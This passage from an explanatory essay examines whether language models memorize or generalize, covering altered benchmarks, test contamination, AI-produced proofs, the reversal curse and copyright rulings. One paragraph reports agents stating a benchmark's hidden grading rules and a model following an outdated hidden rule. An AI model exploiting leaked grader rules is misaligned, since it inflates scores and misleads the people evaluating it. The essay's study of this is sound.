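Three people answered 100 of the questions with the original names and then with the new ones, to check that the questions still made sense. For the two who had never watched the series, accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points in one case and fell by 2.7 in the other. Nobody found a question that the new names had made unanswerable, but everyone saw the original version first, so practice may have hidden some of the difficulty. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models' scores depend strongly on recalling the surface of the text.

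That conclusion goes too far, because replacing the names also makes it harder for a model to use legitimate knowledge. A fan of *The Big Bang Theory* can often tell from a pedantic remark that Sheldon is speaking, even in an episode she has never seen. If the script calls him Jie Zhang, she can't use what she knows about Sheldon nearly as easily. The third person in the human check, who did know the series, became less accurate by 7.2 points. One participant proves little, but this drop is what we would expect if the objection is right. Giving the models short descriptions of the characters made hardly any difference, but a description such as "Energetic, extroverted, and casual" conveys much less than years of episodes.

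Jiang and Ferraro's separate test of memory for scripts has a similar weakness. The model has to name the work a passage comes from, and in their example the passage includes the names Penny, Sheldon and Leonard. A model could answer from the names without remembering any of the script. A better test would use episodes broadcast after the models were trained and keep the original names. Knowledge of the characters would still help, but the models would have no stored script to recall.

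A scene contains most of what a model needs to answer a question about it, and the largest drop on that task was 5.7 points. GPT-4o's 78% score at guessing speakers depends much more on what the model already knew about the series, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would follow a new series.

### Altered problems in math and code

Researchers had already altered tests in mathematics. GSM8K is a collection of school problems, including one in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models and reported lower scores on the new versions, though for some, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. When they added a clause that sounded relevant but did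 not affect the answer, as if Janet's problem had mentioned that five of the eggs were brown, scores fell by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one problem are not 50 independent tests, because a model that finds Janet's eggs confusing will probably get many of them wrong. They therefore estimated the effect of altering the problems with a formula that allows for the difficulty of each template:

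log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + c × γ + u

V is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, u is the difficulty of the template, and γ measures the size of the numbers as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. Janet's problem contains the numerals 16 and 2, so its γ is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. If the models had learned only the original problems, b should be clearly negative.

Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of altering the problems in only 8 of the 20 models when they left out γ. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

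This doesn't show that the other models were reasoning well. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also didn't repeat the experiment with irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops. But lower scores on an altered test aren't evidence of memorization until researchers have ruled out that the new version is harder.

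The opposite result is also ambiguous. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks, altering the programming tasks in steps by rewording the instructions or renaming more and more of the variables. They measured sensitivity, the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. They theorize that memory for exact text fails suddenly when the text changes, while understanding declines gradually.

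One of these models, StarCoder, had a very high sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a benchmark in its training data. That supports the theory. But StarCoder was much less sensitive on CodeContest, another benchmark in its training data.

Surprisingly, all the models had low sensitivity on two benchmarks that researchers had long suspected were in the training data. Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws. Djiré and colleagues interpret this as a sign of generalization, but they also suggest that a model trained on many copies of something may learn to tolerate small changes to it. Near-copies in the training data make that explanation more plausible, because the model has then trained on slightly altered versions. A model that gave the same answer whatever the input would also have low sensitivity.

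### Test questions in the training data

A model can also get a high score because its training data included the test questions and their answers, which is called contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a GSM8K problem that contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model continues "Jerica is" with "twice Louis' age," it has very likely trained on that problem.

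*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the model receives no part of the question it might reproduce. The researchers tested four base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash often wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it even reproduced the misspelling "examble". The table shows how much of three benchmarks each model reproduced this way. The last two columns give each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, before and after the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong.

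| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash goes from first place to last. Its training data almost certainly included these questions, but that doesn't mean its score depended on them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately added test questions to training data. They distinguished storing a question from exploiting it to get a higher score, and found that larger models and more repetition led to more exploitation.

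ERNIE-5.5-Flash scored 91.2% on GSM8K before the adjustment and 17.2% after it. The adjusted score counts only correct answers to the 19.9% of questions the model didn't reproduce, so the model answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with about 92% of the ones it did reproduce. Perhaps it could solve most problems of this kind without having stored them, but it may also have stored many of the remaining questions without writing them out during the test. The adjusted score can't distinguish between these explanations. It probably understates the model's ability, because it gives no credit for reproduced questions the model might have solved anyway.

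Even this test needs a baseline for predictable text. All four models reproduced 12% to 15% of WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model that has one sentence of a pair in its context can write the other without having trained on it, so the researchers don't count these matches as evidence of contamination.

Contamination also seems to affect agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. One task asks for a harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't specify how high or low the voices may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks. The model may have partly guessed these, because choirs have conventional ranges. But it stated hidden rules on 14.3% of tasks while solving them, and its predecessor did so on only 1.6%. *Benchleaking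 Is Accelerating* also cites a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules. A Kimi K3.1 model kept following the old rule, even though the instructions gave it no reason to.

### Proofs that no training text contained

A model can't recite a proof that nobody has written. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a rule for moving the points of a space) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the computer-readable version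 of the proof passed three separate proof checkers.

Any text about the problem that Claude had stored might have supported the opposite conclusion. Go Check Yourself notes that two papers posted online in 2023 claimed that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. But Claude did have related work to build on. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without invariant subspaces in a broader class of spaces.

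This was one of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models on November 20. In October, OpenAI had published results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most required a general argument.

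The models were partly recombining things they had read, but applying a known technique to a problem where nobody had used it is generalization by any ordinary definition, including the one psychologists and machine-learning researchers use. In August, Claude raised the proven share of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says that it drew on decades of earlier research. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognized a technique from one of his own papers in two of OpenAI's proofs, on problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative" and pointed out that mathematicians also tend to reuse a few tricks. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*,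 likewise refers to "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers.

Less famous problems require more caution, because a list of open questions can include some that have already been solved. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them were already in earlier papers. A model that solves such a problem may be recalling an obscure paper that the list's maintainers missed. This is very unlikely for a problem as famous as the invariant subspace problem.

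The proofs refute the claim that language models can only recite. They also show that Mirzadeh and colleagues' view is not true of language models in general, though it may have been true of some of the models the team tested in 2024. The proofs don't show how a model achieved any other score. ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced most of a mathematics benchmark in the same month that Claude's work led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a single model could do both kinds of thing.

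### From a stored sentence to a known fact

Most questions that people ask a chatbot call for a fact that some training text states, rather than a recitation or a proof. A model may be able to recite that text without being able to supply the fact.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They trained small models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, which gave each person's birthday, birthplace, university, employer and a few other details. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to about 97%.

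The likely reason is that the order of the facts affects which cue the model learns to use. If the employer always comes after the same birthday, birthplace and university, the model can predict it from that string of words and may never connect it to the person's name alone. A question such as "Who employs her?" doesn't supply the string. When the order changes from one biography to the next, the name is the only cue that always works. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewriting some people's biographies improved answers about others whose biographies had only one version, so varied wording seems to teach a model a better way of storing facts in general. *Hubble* also found, in much larger models, that paraphrases made facts easier to retrieve from a name.

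So a model could recite "Maria left the milk on the counter overnight" and still be unable to say where Maria left the milk. People usually do nearly the reverse, remembering the fact after they have forgotten the wording. The nearest human parallel may be someone who can sing a song in a language they don't speak.

Models can also recall some facts in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of reversed questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Models fine-tuned on invented facts of the form "A is B" did no better than chance when given B and asked for A.

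*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the problem to training from left to right. The sentence "A is B" directly raises P(B | A), but the reverse question depends on P(A | B). By the rules of probability,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

so if the first term rises and P(A) and P(B) stay the same, P(A | B) should rise too. But nothing in the training requires the model's predictions in the two directions to agree. The failure concerns knowledge in the weights. If "A is B" is in the context, models can usually answer the question either way round.

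Later methods reduce the problem. Some hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in, so that it sometimes has to predict A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two such methods on four benchmarks. Both worked, but only when the training explicitly required the model to predict A. Measurements inside the models suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate entries. A model that answers both questions correctly may therefore have learned two associations rather than a single representation of the fact.

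The opposite can happen as well, when a model holds a fact that it doesn't state. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues examined this in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they compared correct answers with wrong ones and defined knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

K is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which a scoring method scores the correct answer higher. A question with 2 correct and 50 wrong answers has 100 pairs, so scoring the correct answer higher in 90 of them gives K = 0.9. Scoring answers by the probability that the model would write them measures the knowledge the model expresses. Answers can also be scored by a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In three open models, K was on average about 40% higher in relative terms with the classifier than with the probabilities. For some questions,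 the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

This resembles the Bjorks' distinction between how well someone has stored a memory and how easily it comes to mind. The classifier has a somewhat easier task than the model, because it is given the right answer and only has to recognize it, which people also find easier than recall. The researchers also trained the classifier on labeled answers to other questions, so some of its success may come from that training. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model lacks the information when it gives a wrong answer.

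Someone who says that a model "knows" a fact could mean that it can recite a sentence containing the fact, answer a direct question about it, answer the question in reverse, or recognize the right answer internally. In the experiments, some models could do one of these but not another, so it is usually more informative to say which ability a test measured.

### Copies, courts and the comparison with people

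In 2023, OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that its models keep no copies of their training material (quoted by Liu and colleagues). Defenders of AI training often add that a model learns from books as a human reader does. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, accepted a version of this comparison in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025, likening the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, his colleague Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child who learns to write can't flood the market with competing books. The Copyright Office has also rejected it, partly because people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read.

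The evidence on memory mostly supports the Copyright Office. Models learn general patterns from text, as people do, but Llama 3.1 70B could also write out nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel, while readers in Kuhbandner's experiment could pick out the original word only about 60% of the time right after reading. Part of this difference comes from repetition. A popular book can appear in the training data many times, and an actor who rehearses a play can also learn it by heart. The comparison with people matters less in law than it might seem, because the law doesn't treat an actor's memory as a copy of the play, whereas a set of weights is a file that a company can duplicate and sell.

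OpenAI's statement is wrong as a general claim. Models can reproduce long passages that are not in their context, so they must contain the information needed to reproduce them. Whether the law should call that information a "copy" is a separate question, which two European courts answered differently in November 2025.

In Munich, GEMA, an organization that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they generate. The court held that the weights contained the lyrics in a reproducible form and that this counted as copying, even if the lyrics were present only as numerical probabilities. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Researchers reason the same way when they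 compare a match with what a model could have predicted. The legal exception for text and data mining didn't help OpenAI, because it covers copies made to analyze works, not copies that remain in a model. The decision was open to appeal.

A week earlier, in London, Getty Images had lost its main copyright claim against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which had taken place outside the United Kingdom, and argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store Getty's pictures and never had. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

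The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court considered song lyrics that the model had reproduced, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that the weights contained none of the works in question. A court that accepted the London test could still find that a language model is a copy of a book it can reproduce. Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Liu and colleagues cite, have argued that a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy for legal purposes, whether or not it ever outputs the work. Technical evidence can establish how likely a model is to reproduce a passage, and how much more likely it is to do so than for text outside its training data. Such evidence can't settle whether a passage should count as a copy if it comes out once in 1,000 attempts, or if it is detectable in the weights but practically impossible to extract.

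In the United States, a company can win a copyright case even if its model contains copies, because the law permits copying that qualifies as fair use. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the books, and still ruled that training on them was fair use. It was important to his reasoning that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text. He did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

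Chhabria also ruled for Meta, though mainly because the authors had not produced evidence that Llama would harm the market for their books. He noted that nobody had gotten Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the books. That fits Cooper and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized less than 1% of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The model had memorized far more of *Harry Potter*, so the same point would have been much harder to make about that book.

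The American courts also gave weight to whether users can obtain the text, and on this point the evidence favors authors more than a chatbot's ordinary behavior would suggest. Liu and colleagues compared a version of Llama 3.1 405B that had only been pretrained with one further trained to follow instructions. The pretrained version readily reproduced text from books and the instruction-trained version hardly did, but fine-tuning the instruction-trained version on Haruki Murakami's novels brought most of the text back. The instruction training had stopped the model from reciting the books without removing them from its weights.
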